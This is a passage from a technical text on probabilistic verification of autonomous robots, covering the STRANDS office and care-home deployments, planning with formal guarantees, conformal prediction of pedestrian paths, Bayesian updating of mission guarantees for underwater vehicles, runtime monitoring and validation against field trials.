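A recovery counted as successful if no other failure followed within one minute or one metre of travel. There were 900 successful recoveries in 67.7 kilometres, or one every 75 metres on average. Any of the 900 failures could have ended a run. In the office, the successful recoveries clustered near doors and desks.

When something pressed the bumper, a safety switch cut power to the wheels, and somebody had to push the robot clear. People did this successfully about three times a day. The long runs were autonomous in the sense that no engineer had to come, but they depended on office workers and care staff being willing to help. The same robot on a night patrol might have stayed stuck until morning.

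### Learning success rates from logs

The STRANDS robots also learned which routes tended to cause trouble, so that they could avoid failures as well as recover from them. Engineers first marked points on the robot's map, such as on either side of a door, and linked neighbouring points. Each time a robot tried a link, it recorded whether it got through and how long it took.

A component called FreMEn fitted repeating cycles to these records and predicted each link's success probability and travel time at a given hour. The software put the predictions into an MDP and solved it to find a route to the robot's next destination. As the records grew, the probabilities changed, which changed the routes.

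Suppose a robot has tried a corridor 200 times. It failed in 9 of 180 attempts at quiet times and in 8 of 20 at lunchtime. The overall failure rate is 8.5%, but the lunchtime rate is 40%, so a planner that used the overall rate would put the lunchtime risk at less than a quarter of the observed rate. But with only 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the lunchtime rate runs from 19% to 64%. Dividing the day into finer periods would leave even less data in each, so it helps to fit a smooth daily cycle to all the records.

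Pulido Fentanes, Lacerda and colleagues point out in *Now or later?* that a plan can be no better than the robot's predictions. Predictions learned in this way have at least two weaknesses. They rely on repeating cycles, so they miss one-off events such as the decorators' visit. The robot's choices also affect what it learns. If it fails in a corridor several times during its first week, it will start to avoid it and may never discover that someone has since moved the furniture.

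If the records count a link crossing as a success even when the robot needed a push from someone, the learned probability of crossing that link includes the bystander's help and will be too high when the building is empty.

The care-home robot did explore deliberately for its information service. It learned when and where people used its screen, and it scheduled visits both to popular places and to places where the response was uncertain. The number of successful interactions per day rose during the deployment. Hawes and colleagues had no control group, so the rise may have come from residents and staff getting used to the robot.

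### Planning when the task may be impossible

In a building full of people, even the best policy may be unable to guarantee success, because somebody may have closed a door. Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots*, developed a planner for this situation as part of STRANDS. It ranks three aims:

1. Maximise the probability of completing the whole task.
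2. Make as much progress as possible if the whole task becomes impossible.
3. Minimise the expected time.

To measure progress, the software translates the temporal logic formula into an *automaton*, a small diagram that records which parts of the task the robot has done. Each state of the automaton has a distance from completion, and the robot makes progress when that distance falls. The planner combines the automaton with the MDP of the building and runs value iteration with three values for each state instead of one. It compares actions by probability first, then breaks ties by progress and any remaining ties by time.

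In one example, a robot must check three rooms without entering a spot where it would block a fire exit. Each door is open with probability 0.9. One move on the most direct route takes the robot to the forbidden spot 20% of the time. The planner chooses a detour, and the computed probability of checking all three rooms is 0.9³ = 0.729. With the risky move, it would be 0.8 × 0.729 = 0.583.

If the robot finds a door closed, it can no longer complete the task. A standard policy that only maximises the probability of success has no instructions for this case, so the robot stops. Under the new policy, the robot continues to the next room and, by the same figures, checks an average of 2.7 rooms, compared with 2.44 if it stops at the first closed door.

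The planner also gives separate expected times for success and failure. In the example, these are 18.27 and 14.58 seconds, with an overall mean of 17.27 seconds. Failure takes less time because the robot enters fewer rooms. A scheduler that allowed only the overall mean would tend to start the next job too early when the task succeeded.

The strict ranking has a drawback when the probabilities come from logs. Suppose the robot got through one route in 96 of 100 attempts and another in 95 of 100. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the planner will choose the first route even if it takes ten minutes longer. Lacerda and colleagues note that a tolerance between the aims would be easy to add, but they expected it to make little difference in their application.

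The MDP also describes the building at only one time. In an example from Lacerda and colleagues, a robot gets stuck near a staff kitchen 10% of the time at 9 a.m. and 40% of the time at lunch. If a job starts just before lunch and continues into it, the planner keeps using the earlier figures unless the software builds and solves a new model. The researchers accept this because adding the time of day to every state would make the model much larger.

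Doors create a similar difficulty. The basic model assumes that a door the robot has found open stays open, although someone may close it. An alternative version discards the observation after use, so the robot has to check the door again.

### A delivery between two people

The planner ran on real robots during STRANDS, in deployments of up to four months. One task was to carry objects between people in an innovation centre in Milton Keynes. The robot's map had 94 places across more than 2,000 square metres, with four doors that it had to wait for someone to hold open. The robot went to the sender, asked for the object and waited for a button press. It then took the object to the receiver. If the receiver did not respond, it tried to return the object to the sender. Finally, it drove to a parking place so that it would not stand awkwardly beside someone.

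The model had 10,976 states, or 16,672 when combined with the automaton. It took less than 7 seconds in total to build the model, solve it and prepare the policy for the robot, so the robot could compute a new plan for each job.

The requirement needs careful reading. It counts the task as complete if the receiver takes the object, if the sender takes it back, or if the sender never hands it over. Suppose the sender responds 80% of the time, both at the start and when the robot comes back, and the receiver responds 70% of the time. Even if the robot never gets stuck, the outcomes are as follows:

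| Outcome | Calculation | Probability | Meets the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender does not respond | 0.2 | 0.200 | Yes |
| Object delivered | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.560 | Yes |
| Object returned | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.192 | Yes |
| Object left in the basket | 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.048 | No |

The robot meets the requirement with probability 0.952 but delivers the object only 56% of the time. The requirement is reasonable for a robot that has other jobs and cannot wait forever, but an office manager who saw only the 0.952 figure would expect far more deliveries than the robot would make.

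The deployments show that the planner is fast and robust enough for daily use. However, Lacerda and colleagues do not compare the predicted probabilities and times with what happened on real deliveries, for example by checking whether tasks with a computed success probability of 0.9 succeeded nine times out of ten.

### Deadlines and crowds

A mean time is little use to someone who needs a delivery by a deadline. *Multi-Objective Policy Generation for Mobile Robots Under Probabilistic Time-Bounded Guarantees* (Lacerda, Parker and Hawes) considers a care-home robot that has to bring water to staff before a deadline and may entertain residents if it has time to spare. Crossing between the entrance area and the kitchen takes about 15 seconds in 80% of cases and about 90 seconds in the other 20%, when the area is crowded.

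Each crossing takes 30 seconds on average, so a job with four such crossings takes an average of two minutes. With a deadline of four minutes, the robot will be on time if no more than two crossings are crowded. If the crossings are independent, the chance of this is 97.3%. But a lunch crowd tends to persist from one crossing to the next. If the area is either clear or crowded for all four crossings, the chance of being on time falls to 80%, although the mean time is the same. As with the dark doorways, the timed MDP gives the higher figure, 97.3%, unless its state records the crowding.

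To meet a deadline, the policy must depend on elapsed time, so that the robot can stop to show a resident a video when it is early and go straight on when it is late. Adding elapsed time multiplies the number of states, so the planner first solves the problem without it and discards actions that are not part of any good compromise between speed and entertainment. It then adds elapsed time to the smaller model. In simulation, this removed many states with little loss in plan quality. The researchers wrote the probabilities by hand but suggest learning them from data on a real robot.

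### Checking a care robot's rules

A home robot also needs rules about when to do what, and these can conflict even if it never gets stuck. Suppose one rule tells it to alert the resident if the fridge door stays open, and a rule with higher priority sends it to the front door whenever the bell rings. The engineer wants to know whether

G (fridge open → F alert)

holds, meaning that whenever the fridge is open, an alert eventually follows. A model checker would find a counterexample in which the bell rings every time the robot is about to speak. If the model allows only one visitor an hour, the requirement holds. The result therefore depends on what the model allows people to do.

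In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, Webster, Dixon and Fisher (2015) studied this kind of decision-making in the Care-O-bot, an assistant robot in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, an ordinary-looking home used for experiments. They modelled the robot's planner and its surroundings in Brahms, a language for describing how people and machines work together, which NASA has used for teams of astronauts and robots. Software then translated the model into the input language of the model checker SPIN.

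They verified four sample properties based on the robot's requirements, then made the model of the resident more realistic in three stages, rechecking the properties each time. In the first stage, the modelled resident followed a log of activities from real experiments, in a fixed order. The second stage let those activities happen in any order, and the third let them overlap, since a person may watch television while eating.

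The later results are stronger because the model allows more behaviour. Following the log in order covers only one sequence of events, whereas allowing ten activities to happen once each in any order covers about 3.6 million. The checker treats all of these sequences as possible and none as more likely than another, so a failure could come from a sequence that no resident would ever follow.

A model built from a log still omits anything that did not happen during the recording, such as a fall or a resident trying to confuse the robot. The proof also covers only the high-level planner, so it can show that the robot will go to the kitchen when asked, but not that it will avoid someone's foot on the way. The project therefore combined verification with simulation-based testing and trials with users.

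The rules may also change after the robot arrives, because residents want to personalise it. *Use and usability of software verification methods to detect behaviour interference* (Koay, Webster and colleagues, 2021) studied using verification to find conflicts between behaviours while people teach a home robot. This could help a resident who adds a rule without remembering the existing ones, provided the software can explain the conflict in terms the resident understands.

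### Putting numbers on human behaviour

Engineers who want a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer need to know how often people take particular actions. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe several sources for these figures. Researchers have learned patterns of insulin-pump use from clinical data, estimated error rates in a pharmacy from expert judgements, and represented a car driver with a general model of human cognition. Logs are the most direct source, but they record how people use the existing system, and people may behave differently with a redesigned one.

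*Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2025) plans work for two people and two robots in a Portuguese vineyard. Only people harvest grapes and only robots monitor the vines, but either can photograph leaves to identify the variety. A person succeeds at this with probability 0.99 and a robot with 0.97. A person may retry a task up to 5 times and a robot up to 10. The whole mission must succeed with probability at least 0.95.

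The method first uses a fast planner that ignores chance to find a workable plan. It then adds the probabilities and searches for versions of the plan that balance cost and reliability well, using probabilistic model checking to evaluate them. If a task fails or a requirement changes, the software first looks for another plan among those it has already found. It plans from scratch only if nothing else works.

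The retries greatly improve the robot's chance of success. A robot with four identification tasks and one attempt at each has a 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, chance of completing them all, which is too low. One retry per task raises this to 99.6%. As with repeated sensor readings, the gain is smaller if the failures share a cause, such as a broken radio link.

The model of the workers is equally simple. Harvesting adds 3 units of fatigue to the cost of a plan, but it doesn't reduce the worker's chance of success, which stays at 1.00 all day. The planner therefore favours plans that tire people less, but it cannot predict that a tired worker will make more mistakes. An engineer could add a fatigue level to the state, given data on how fatigue affects each task.

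### Predicting where people will walk

To plan a path through a corridor, a robot has to predict where the people in it will be over the next few seconds. Results from the 2015 STRANDS office deployment give some idea of how difficult this is. The robot recorded 42,850 walking paths, averaging 2.44 metres. Software grouped a selection of these into typical movements, such as approaching a desk, and then tried to identify the movement from the first fifth of a new path. Its F1 score, which combines missed and false identifications and is 1 for a perfect result, was 0.29 with one week of training data and 0.53 with five weeks.

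*Conformal prediction* turns an imperfect predictor into one with a known error rate. It needs n recorded paths that were not used to train the predictor. For each path i, the engineer finds the largest distance between the person's actual position yₜ and the predicted position ŷₜ at any time t:

Rᵢ = maxₜ ‖yₜ − ŷₜ‖

The engineer then sorts these errors and takes as the radius C the one whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. For a new person,

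P(‖yₜ − ŷₜ‖ ≤ C at every time t) ≥ 1 − δ

With 199 recorded paths and δ = 0.05, C is the 190th smallest error. If C is 0.8 metres, the person will stay within 0.8 metres of the predicted path with probability at least 95%. The robot adds its own radius and the person's to C, and plans a route that stays at least that far from every predicted position.

If the new path comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 200. The chance that it is one of the 190 smallest is therefore at least 190/200. This holds even if the predictor is poor, and whatever distribution the errors follow. But a poor predictor makes the circles larger, and they can grow until the robot has no room to pass.

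The 95% applies to one person on one occasion. If five people are in the corridor, the chance that all of them stay inside their circles is only guaranteed to be at least 75%. The 95% is also an average over everyone. Suppose 10% of the people in a care home use walking frames and stay inside the circle only 60% of the time, while everyone else does so 98.9% of the time. The average is still 95%, but the people whom a collision would hurt most leave their circles most often. Using a separate radius for each group would solve this, if the robot can tell the groups apart and has enough recordings of each.

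The same reasoning can apply to whole missions. *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models* (2023) proves that robots following instructions in ordinary language will complete at least a fraction 1 − α of new missions. This guarantee requires that the new missions come from the same distribution as the calibration missions and that users give correct help when the robots ask.

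### When people react to the robot

The requirement that new paths come from the same source as the recorded ones is hard to meet around a moving robot. Recordings of people in a corridor without a robot contain no reactions to one. Recordings made by the robot itself, as in STRANDS, include reactions, but only to its behaviour at the time.

Suppose a new policy makes the robot pass closer to people, and 10% of them now stop or step sideways when they would previously have walked on. In the worst case, all of them leave the predicted circle. If the other 90% behave as before, the guarantee then drops from 95% to 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. These errors would also tend to occur when the robot is close to people, which is when they matter most.

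Recording people again under the new policy and recalculating the radius may not solve the problem, because a different radius changes the robot's route, which may change people's reactions again. An engineer could repeat the process until the radius stops changing, but it may never stop. A cleaner approach is to keep the policy fixed, including the radius, and test it on new people. The test measures how often people leave the circles under that policy, as long as their habits do not change as they get used to the robot.

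Another option is to avoid predicting people at all. The passive safety proof by Mitsch and colleagues assumes only that people stay below a known top speed, so a person can step in any direction without breaking the guarantee. Suppose people move at up to 1.5 metres per second, the robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and its reaction delay is 0.2 seconds. If it does not speed up during the delay, it needs this much clearance:

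| Robot speed | Clearance needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 1.3 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 2.5 m |

In a corridor 2 metres wide, even the slower robot would have to stop for almost everyone who walked past. It would be safe but might never finish its deliveries. Engineers can combine the approaches by having the robot plan routes with the predicted circles and brake whenever a person comes within the clearance distance. An unexpected reaction would then delay the robot but not cause it to hit anyone while driving. Neither method prevents a frail resident from stumbling over a robot that has stopped.

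### Standards and law

The international standard ISO 13482, published in 2014, sets safety requirements for personal care robots that are not medical devices. It covers robots that fetch and carry, robots that support a person's movement and robots that people ride on. Manufacturers have to identify hazards, reduce the risks and check the result. The standard also sets reliability levels for safety functions such as the protective stop. One common level, performance level d, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. That figure covers only faults in the safety system. A protective stop that works without a fault can still act too late if the software wrongly predicts which way a person will turn.

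The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It requires an autonomous mobile machine either to work in an enclosed, protected area or to carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. A care-home robot needs the detection devices because it works among people. Manufacturers must also consider the psychological stress that working alongside a machine can cause, which a collision probability does not measure.

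The regulation has further rules for machines whose behaviour keeps developing as they learn. Their control systems must not let them act outside their defined task and movement space. For software that performs a safety function, the machine must be able to record data about safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. An independent body must assess any safety function that relies on machine learning of this kind.

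A robot that learns only which corridors are busy might fall outside these stricter rules, because a wrong prediction delays it and a separate system still stops it in front of people. But if the learned predictions determine how close the robot may come to a person, they perform a safety function. Neither the standard nor the regulation requires a formal proof. A manufacturer can use one as evidence for the risk assessment, but would also have to justify the proof's assumptions about how fast people move and how they react.

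## Updating the guarantee from operating data

A guarantee computed before a mission rests on what the engineer knew that day. By the third hour, weed may have fouled the propeller, the water may be murkier than on earlier dives, and some of the original estimates may turn out to have been wrong from the start. The remedy is to repeat part of the verification while the robot works:

1. Record what happens, such as each attempt at a task and its outcome.
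2. Re-estimate the model's transition probabilities from the record.
3. Recompute the guarantee for the rest of the mission.
4. Continue if it still meets the requirement. Otherwise replan or stop.

The STRANDS robots used operating data to update their corridor success rates and planned new routes, but they used a single estimate for each rate. Later methods also track how wrong the estimates could be.

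The third step has to be quick, so Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, do the slow computation on shore. They leave the uncertain probabilities as symbols, and the model checker PRISM produces a formula for the guarantee in terms of those symbols. The software on board only has to insert the latest values.

### Updating a probability from a short log

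Suppose an underwater vehicle must turn three valves and may try each one twice. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the whole mission succeeds with probability (1 − (1 − p)²)³. Tank tests suggest that p is 0.8, which gives a mission probability of 0.885, above the 0.75 that the operator requires.

At the site, the vehicle succeeds in only 4 of its first 10 attempts. Bayesian updating combines this log with the earlier belief, called the *prior*. The engineer has to say how much the prior is worth, expressed as a number of imaginary attempts. If it is worth 20, the new estimate is

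p = (20 × 0.8 + 4) / (20 + 10) = 0.667

and the mission probability drops to 0.70, below the requirement. If the engineer had valued the tank tests at 200 attempts, the estimate would be 0.781 and the mission would still pass at 0.86. Both calculations use the same log, so the decision depends on a weight that the engineer may find hard to justify.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues therefore let the engineer give ranges, such as a prior value of p between 0.7 and 0.9 with a weight of 10 to 40 attempts. The software finds the lowest and highest estimates that any combination produces. For 4 successes in 10 attempts, the lowest is (10 × 0.7 + 4)/20 = 0.55 and the highest is (40 × 0.9 + 4)/50 = 0.80.

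| Log | Range for p | Range for the mission |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.97 |
| 8 successes in 10 | 0.72 to 0.88 | 0.78 to 0.96 |
| 4 successes in 10 | 0.55 to 0.80 | 0.51 to 0.88 |

Ten attempts that agree with the prior narrow the range. If they contradict it, which statisticians call *prior-data conflict*, the range widens. The widening is a warning to the vehicle that its surroundings may differ from those the engineer assumed.

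Priors for individual transitions are hard to obtain, because few operators could say how often a robot arm fails at one particular step. *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters* (Gerasimou and Zhao, 2026) estimates them from figures that operators do know. In its fruit-picking example, experts recall about 200 missions with a success rate of 0.8 and an average time of 4.75 seconds, and an optimiser searches for transition probabilities that reproduce both figures. One figure would not be enough, because a success rate of 0.8 could mean that the robot always positions itself correctly but fails to pick one fruit in five, or that its only failures come from misplacing itself one time in five.

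### The valve-turning case

The valve example comes from PANDORA, a European project on underwater vehicles that keep working when things go wrong. *Toward persistent autonomous intervention in a subsea panel* describes how the project's vehicle, Girona 500, turned valves on a panel in a water tank while handling errors. The project held other trials in Loch Linnhe in Scotland and in harbour conditions near Girona, according to *The PANDORA project* (2016).

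Zhao, Robu and colleagues built a three-layer Markov chain of this mission. The top layer holds normal operation, such as searching for the panel. The middle layer holds unsafe states from which the vehicle may recover, such as low visibility in muddy water. The bottom layer holds failures, some of them catastrophic. An engineer can take the top layer from the robot's planner and the other two from a conventional safety analysis. The planner also supplies the policy, which here picks one of two search speeds at random.

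The 50 missions they analyse came from PRISM's simulator, with probabilities informed by PANDORA, although their abstract mentions data from a real-world deployment. The first 49 missions included 1,566 steps of searching at one of the two speeds. The vehicle found the panel on 85 of these steps, entered low visibility on 301 and carried on searching on the other 1,180. Before the update, the chance of finding the panel was put at 0.01 to 0.1 per step, and this prior was given the same weight as 100 to 300 observed steps. Updating on the mission data narrowed the range to between 0.047 and 0.062, and the simulator's true value was 0.05.

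With all the parameters updated, the next mission had a 0.857 to 0.961 probability of success and a 0.0008 to 0.0016 probability of catastrophic failure. During that mission, both ranges first widened, partly because the vehicle searched at one of its speeds for 100 steps without finding the panel. It found the panel on step 101, and the ranges began to narrow.

These ranges show how much the estimate varies with the prior. They are not confidence intervals, because they do not account for chance variation in the logged data. For one of the eight parameters, the computed range was 0.0014 to 0.0032, but the true value in the simulator was 0.001. A few chance events had raised both ends of the range.

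### Failures that have never happened

Catastrophic failures need different treatment because the operating log usually contains none. If one occurs, engineers redesign the robot, and the old log no longer describes the redesigned version. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when there are few or no failures, conclusions are "seriously sensitive" to assumptions hidden in the prior.

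In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the engineer states only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that this failure cannot happen". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the highest estimate of the failure probability.

Call the engineer's confidence θ, and suppose the robot has been exposed to the danger n times without failing. The worst prior puts the remaining probability, 1 − θ, on a single failure probability q. A large q would make the clean record very unlikely, so the record counts strongly against it. A tiny q would do little harm even if it were true. The worst value lies in between, near 1/(n + 1), and Zhao, Robu and colleagues show that the estimate is at most

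(1 − θ)/θ × 1/(n + 1) × (1 − 1/(n + 1))ⁿ

The last factor is close to 0.37 when n is large. Here are the estimates for a robot with 100 clean exposures, with the risk over 50 more if each estimate is exact:

| Prior belief | Failure probability per exposure | Risk over 50 more |
|---|---|---|
| None, using the observed frequency | 0 | 0 |
| Every failure probability equally likely | 0.0098 | 39% |
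| 1 in 10,000, worth 10,000 exposures | 0.0001 | 0.5% |
| 50% confident that failure is impossible | at most 0.0037 | 17% |
| 90% confident | at most 0.0004 | 2% |
| 99% confident | at most 0.00004 | 0.2% |

Every row uses the same log. The conservative method still depends on the prior, but it reduces the prior to one statement that a reviewer can challenge.

In the valve-turning case, the engineer's confidence was 90% and the estimated failure probability in low visibility was 0.000032 per step, about three times the simulator's true value. The formula gives this estimate after roughly 1,280 steps without a failure. A vehicle with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 per step, about thirty times the estimate, would still complete that many steps without a failure 28% of the time. The low estimate therefore depends heavily on the 90% confidence being justified.

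The updated guarantee also depends on each step being an independent test. If a thruster clogs only in one kind of silt, a hundred steps through ordinary mud provide no evidence about that failure. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, note that small departures from independence can change conservative results significantly. They also stress that the method is conservative only for a particular claim. The prior that gives the worst average failure probability may not give the worst probability of surviving the next 50 exposures, so the engineer has to redo the analysis for each claim.

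### Cleaning mooring chains

The longer a vehicle works close to a heavy chain, the more likely it is to damage the chain or itself. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, account for this with a *continuous-time Markov chain*, which gives each event a rate instead of a probability per step. If an event has a rate of 0.02 per minute, its chance of happening within t minutes is 1 − e^(−0.02t), or 18% in ten minutes. Their model gives each uncertain rate as a range, much as an interval MDP does with probabilities.

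The simulated vehicle inspects six chains that anchor floating wind turbines and removes marine growth with a water jet. A cleaning attempt can succeed, fail or cause catastrophic damage. Before each attempt, the software checks the possible plans for cleaning or skipping the remaining chains. A plan passes if the probability of catastrophic failure is at most 5% and the expected energy use does not exceed the energy left in the battery. The vehicle follows the passing plan that cleans the most chains.

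Failed attempts are common enough to estimate their rate with ranges of priors, using the same formula as before with time in place of the number of attempts. Damage should never happen, and each chain needs to be cleaned successfully only once, so an extended form of conservative Bayesian inference is used for the rates of damage and successful cleaning. This method gives a lower limit as well as an upper one, because the cautious estimate for a desirable event, such as finishing a chain, is the low one.

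For the damage rate, the engineer's partial belief was roughly as follows: 88% confidence in a rate below 10⁻⁸ per unit of time, 10% in a rate between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, and 2% in something higher. That last 2% turns out to dominate. With these figures, the paper's simpler formula puts the upper limit after t units of undamaged cleaning at about

(0.02 × 0.37)/(0.88 × t) = 0.0084/t

for any mission of ordinary length. The risk over a further period as long as the clean one is therefore about 0.8%, and to stay within 5% the vehicle could plan about six times as much cleaning as it has already done safely. Clean hours from earlier missions are valuable for this reason. They stop helping eventually, since the limit never falls below about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, however long the record.

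In the mission that Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues describe, the vehicle needed three attempts to clean the third chain. Eight plans included cleaning that chain. All eight passed before the first attempt, seven before the second and five before the third, which succeeded. Each failure used energy and widened the computed ranges. The paper's supplement describes a case where the first three attempts at a chain failed. The time spent cleaning without success lowered the estimated success rate, which increased the expected exposure to damage. By the fourth attempt, the lower end of the range for the probability of avoiding catastrophe had dropped below 0.95 for every plan, so the vehicle skipped the chain.

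Model checking took nearly all the computing time, and the number of plans doubles with each remaining chain. The vehicle ran in a simulator built on MOOS-IvP, software that real underwater vehicles also use. The method assumes that the vehicle always knows its state, including whether the chain is clean.

### When old data outweighs new

A long log makes estimates precise, but it can also make them slow to change. In the valve-turning case, the results of 49 missions became the prior for the fiftieth. Suppose those results keep their full weight, and the vehicle then meets water so murky that it enters low visibility on 25 of its next 50 search steps. The estimated chance of this per step moves only from 0.18–0.24 to 0.19–0.25. The range doesn't widen, so the engineer gets no warning. If the engineer resets the prior's weight to the equivalent of 100 to 300 steps, the range widens to 0.22–0.33,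 which shows that the new data conflict with the log.

Another option is to give recent observations more weight than old ones. In *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues (2025) do this for a robot arm that helps people put on a jacket. The software estimates how often the garment snags and how often the person or the robot can free it. It then inserts these estimates into formulas prepared in advance, and slows or stops the arm if the calculated risk is too high.

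If a task succeeded in 180 of 200 attempts and then in only 4 of the next 10, its overall success rate is still 88%. Halving an observation's weight for every ten that follow it lowers the estimate to about 65%, but it also limits the estimate to about 30 observations' worth of data, however long the log. That limit is tolerable for estimating how often snags occur, but estimating the rate of catastrophic failures requires every failure-free hour on record.

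Rafiq and colleagues ran physical trials of the arm's immediate responses to snags and complaints of discomfort. They evaluated the verification layer only by calculation, over ranges of possible probabilities.

### What a monitor can detect

Runtime monitoring can also check the robot's behaviour against a list of rules, without recomputing a guarantee. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), monitors can handle more complex robots than verification before deployment can, but they give weaker guarantees.

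In the clearest recent use on a real machine, software monitored an autonomous road vehicle but did not recompute the chance of a safe journey. *SENTIL* (2026) reports that during two hours of driving, a Raspberry Pi computer checked 60 requirements 85 times a second and never missed a deadline. It flagged 23 violations, counting both times the vehicle crossed a limit and times it only came close. For an inspection robot at a UK nuclear site, *Safe-ROS* (2025) proposes a separate safety function, and its developers used model checking on the software agent that performs it. Because the function is separate from the planner, a planning error need not disable both.

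A monitor that compares event counts with a model can sometimes reveal a fault in the robot's own sensing. Zhao, Robu and colleagues consider a vehicle that enters muddy water without its sensors detecting the change. It keeps searching at its clear-water speed, which is too fast, and it neither finds the panel nor reports low visibility. Several parameters then conflict with their priors at once. At the rates in the log, though, a healthy vehicle would also have 16 uneventful steps in a row about one time in a hundred, so the faulty vehicle would drive too fast for at least that many steps before the software had much evidence of a fault.

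Operating data can show a change in frequency only for events that the model includes and that happen often. For example, an unmapped cable does not affect the counts until the robot hits it.

Sensor noise also makes monitoring harder, because the monitor has to infer danger from imperfect readings. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) compares monitors that estimate the probability of a violation in the next few steps. In a benchmark where one robot tracks another's position, a monitor that used a single estimate for each probability understated the risk in almost half the test sequences, while one that used probability ranges almost always overstated it. The difference was usually small, but it could be large in situations the training data rarely covered. The monitor with ranges also became less reliable when its model left out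 relevant variables. Even an ideal monitor makes mistakes, because a safe situation and a dangerous one can produce the same readings. All these tests used computer models.

An accurate alarm can still come too late. A vehicle that travels at 0.6 metres per second can accurately measure a current of 0.7 metres per second once inside it, but by then it cannot travel back against it. The modelled inspection robot in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* halts and waits for retrieval once its radiation dose passes a critical threshold. If the radiation is strong where it stops, waiting adds to the dose.

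Updating the model therefore cannot replace the checks that safe-exploration methods make before a robot enters a place. These checks matter most where retreat is hard, such as under ice, where a vehicle cannot respond to every warning by surfacing.

### Abandoning missions too soon

Operators may object that this caution makes robots give up unnecessarily. The vehicle that skipped a chain after three failures had damaged nothing, and someone now has to send another vehicle or a human team. The upper limit on its damage rate came largely from a 2% belief unsupported by evidence. Operators may also switch the monitor off if a robot keeps returning with its work unfinished.

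If losing the vehicle costs 50 times as much as a second visit, skipping the chain is worthwhile whenever the true risk of loss exceeds 2%. A computed range of 0.1% to 5% includes that threshold, so it shows the operator that better evidence could change the decision. A single estimate of 1% would hide this. Better evidence might be more hours without a failure, or tests that justify a stronger prior. The robot can also respond to risk without abandoning the whole task. The chain-cleaning vehicle skipped one chain and went on to the next, and the dressing robot can slow down before it stops.

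This reply works only if the requirement reflects the cost of a loss. If the vehicle is cheap and the support ship is expensive, a 5% limit could be too strict, and the operator should change the limit openly instead of adjusting the prior until the plan passes. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues do not report how often a less cautious vehicle would have cleaned the skipped chains unharmed, so the amount of cleaning lost to unnecessary caution is unknown.

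Field records would not easily supply that figure either. When a robot stops and nothing bad happens, the log does not show whether it needed to stop. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss this problem for a monitor that makes a road vehicle brake. To judge whether braking was necessary, an analyst has to simulate what would have happened without it, using data recorded just before the monitor intervened, and the answer depends on the simulation. Salako and Muhammad also found that logs which count errors without separating needless interventions from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. An operator who wants to relax a cautious monitor therefore needs a detailed record of the moments before each stop, as well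 as a count of the missions the monitor cut short.

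## Comparing verified predictions with field results

Detailed records of each mission also let an operator check whether the original guarantee was right. Suppose a model checker gives a survey vehicle a 95% chance of coming home, and the vehicle comes home from its first four missions. If the 95% is correct, four successes in a row have an 81% chance. If the true figure is only 80%, they still have a 41% chance, so the four missions hardly distinguish a good prediction from a poor one. A fair comparison takes more preparation:

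1. Write down the prediction, and the conditions it applies to, before the trial.
2. Define what counts as a failure.
3. Run enough trials to tell a correct prediction from a wrong one.
4. Trace each mismatch to its cause.

### Fixing the prediction and defining failure

An engineer who sees the field results before making a prediction can adjust the model until it matches them. The adjusted model may fit those runs well, but nobody has tested whether it can predict new ones.

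The robot's software has to stay fixed too. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) tests a robot planner built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that takes written instructions. All 165 runs of the complete system used the same instructions. If the developers had improved them halfway through, the success rate would have been an average over two planners.

The same paper defines a hazardous action as an irreversible action sent to the robot while at least one of the action's preconditions is false. Software can score this automatically because the simulator stores the true state of everything in it. In the field, someone would have to check afterwards whether the preconditions had been true.

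The rule for counting interrupted runs should also be set before the trials. Suppose a robot completes 16 of 20 runs and fails in two, and an engineer stops the other two as a precaution. The success rate is 80% if the stopped runs count as failures, 89% if they are excluded, and 90% if they count as successes. Each choice is defensible, so an engineer who chooses after seeing the results can pick the rate closest to the prediction.

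### How many clean runs are enough

If every run fails independently with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

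The 63% is an upper bound on the failure rate and does not mean that the robot probably fails most of the time. A robot that failed in 63% of runs would still complete three in a row about one time in twenty, so three clean runs cannot rule out that rate. When the number of clean runs, n, is larger, the bound is close to 3/n, so reducing it tenfold takes about ten times as many runs.

The first row of the table applies to the three safe runs in the Corsham mine. Zhao and colleagues required a damage probability of at most 5% for their chain-cleaning vehicle. Demonstrating that this way would take 59 missions without damage. Showing a failure rate below 1% would take about ten months at one mission a day.

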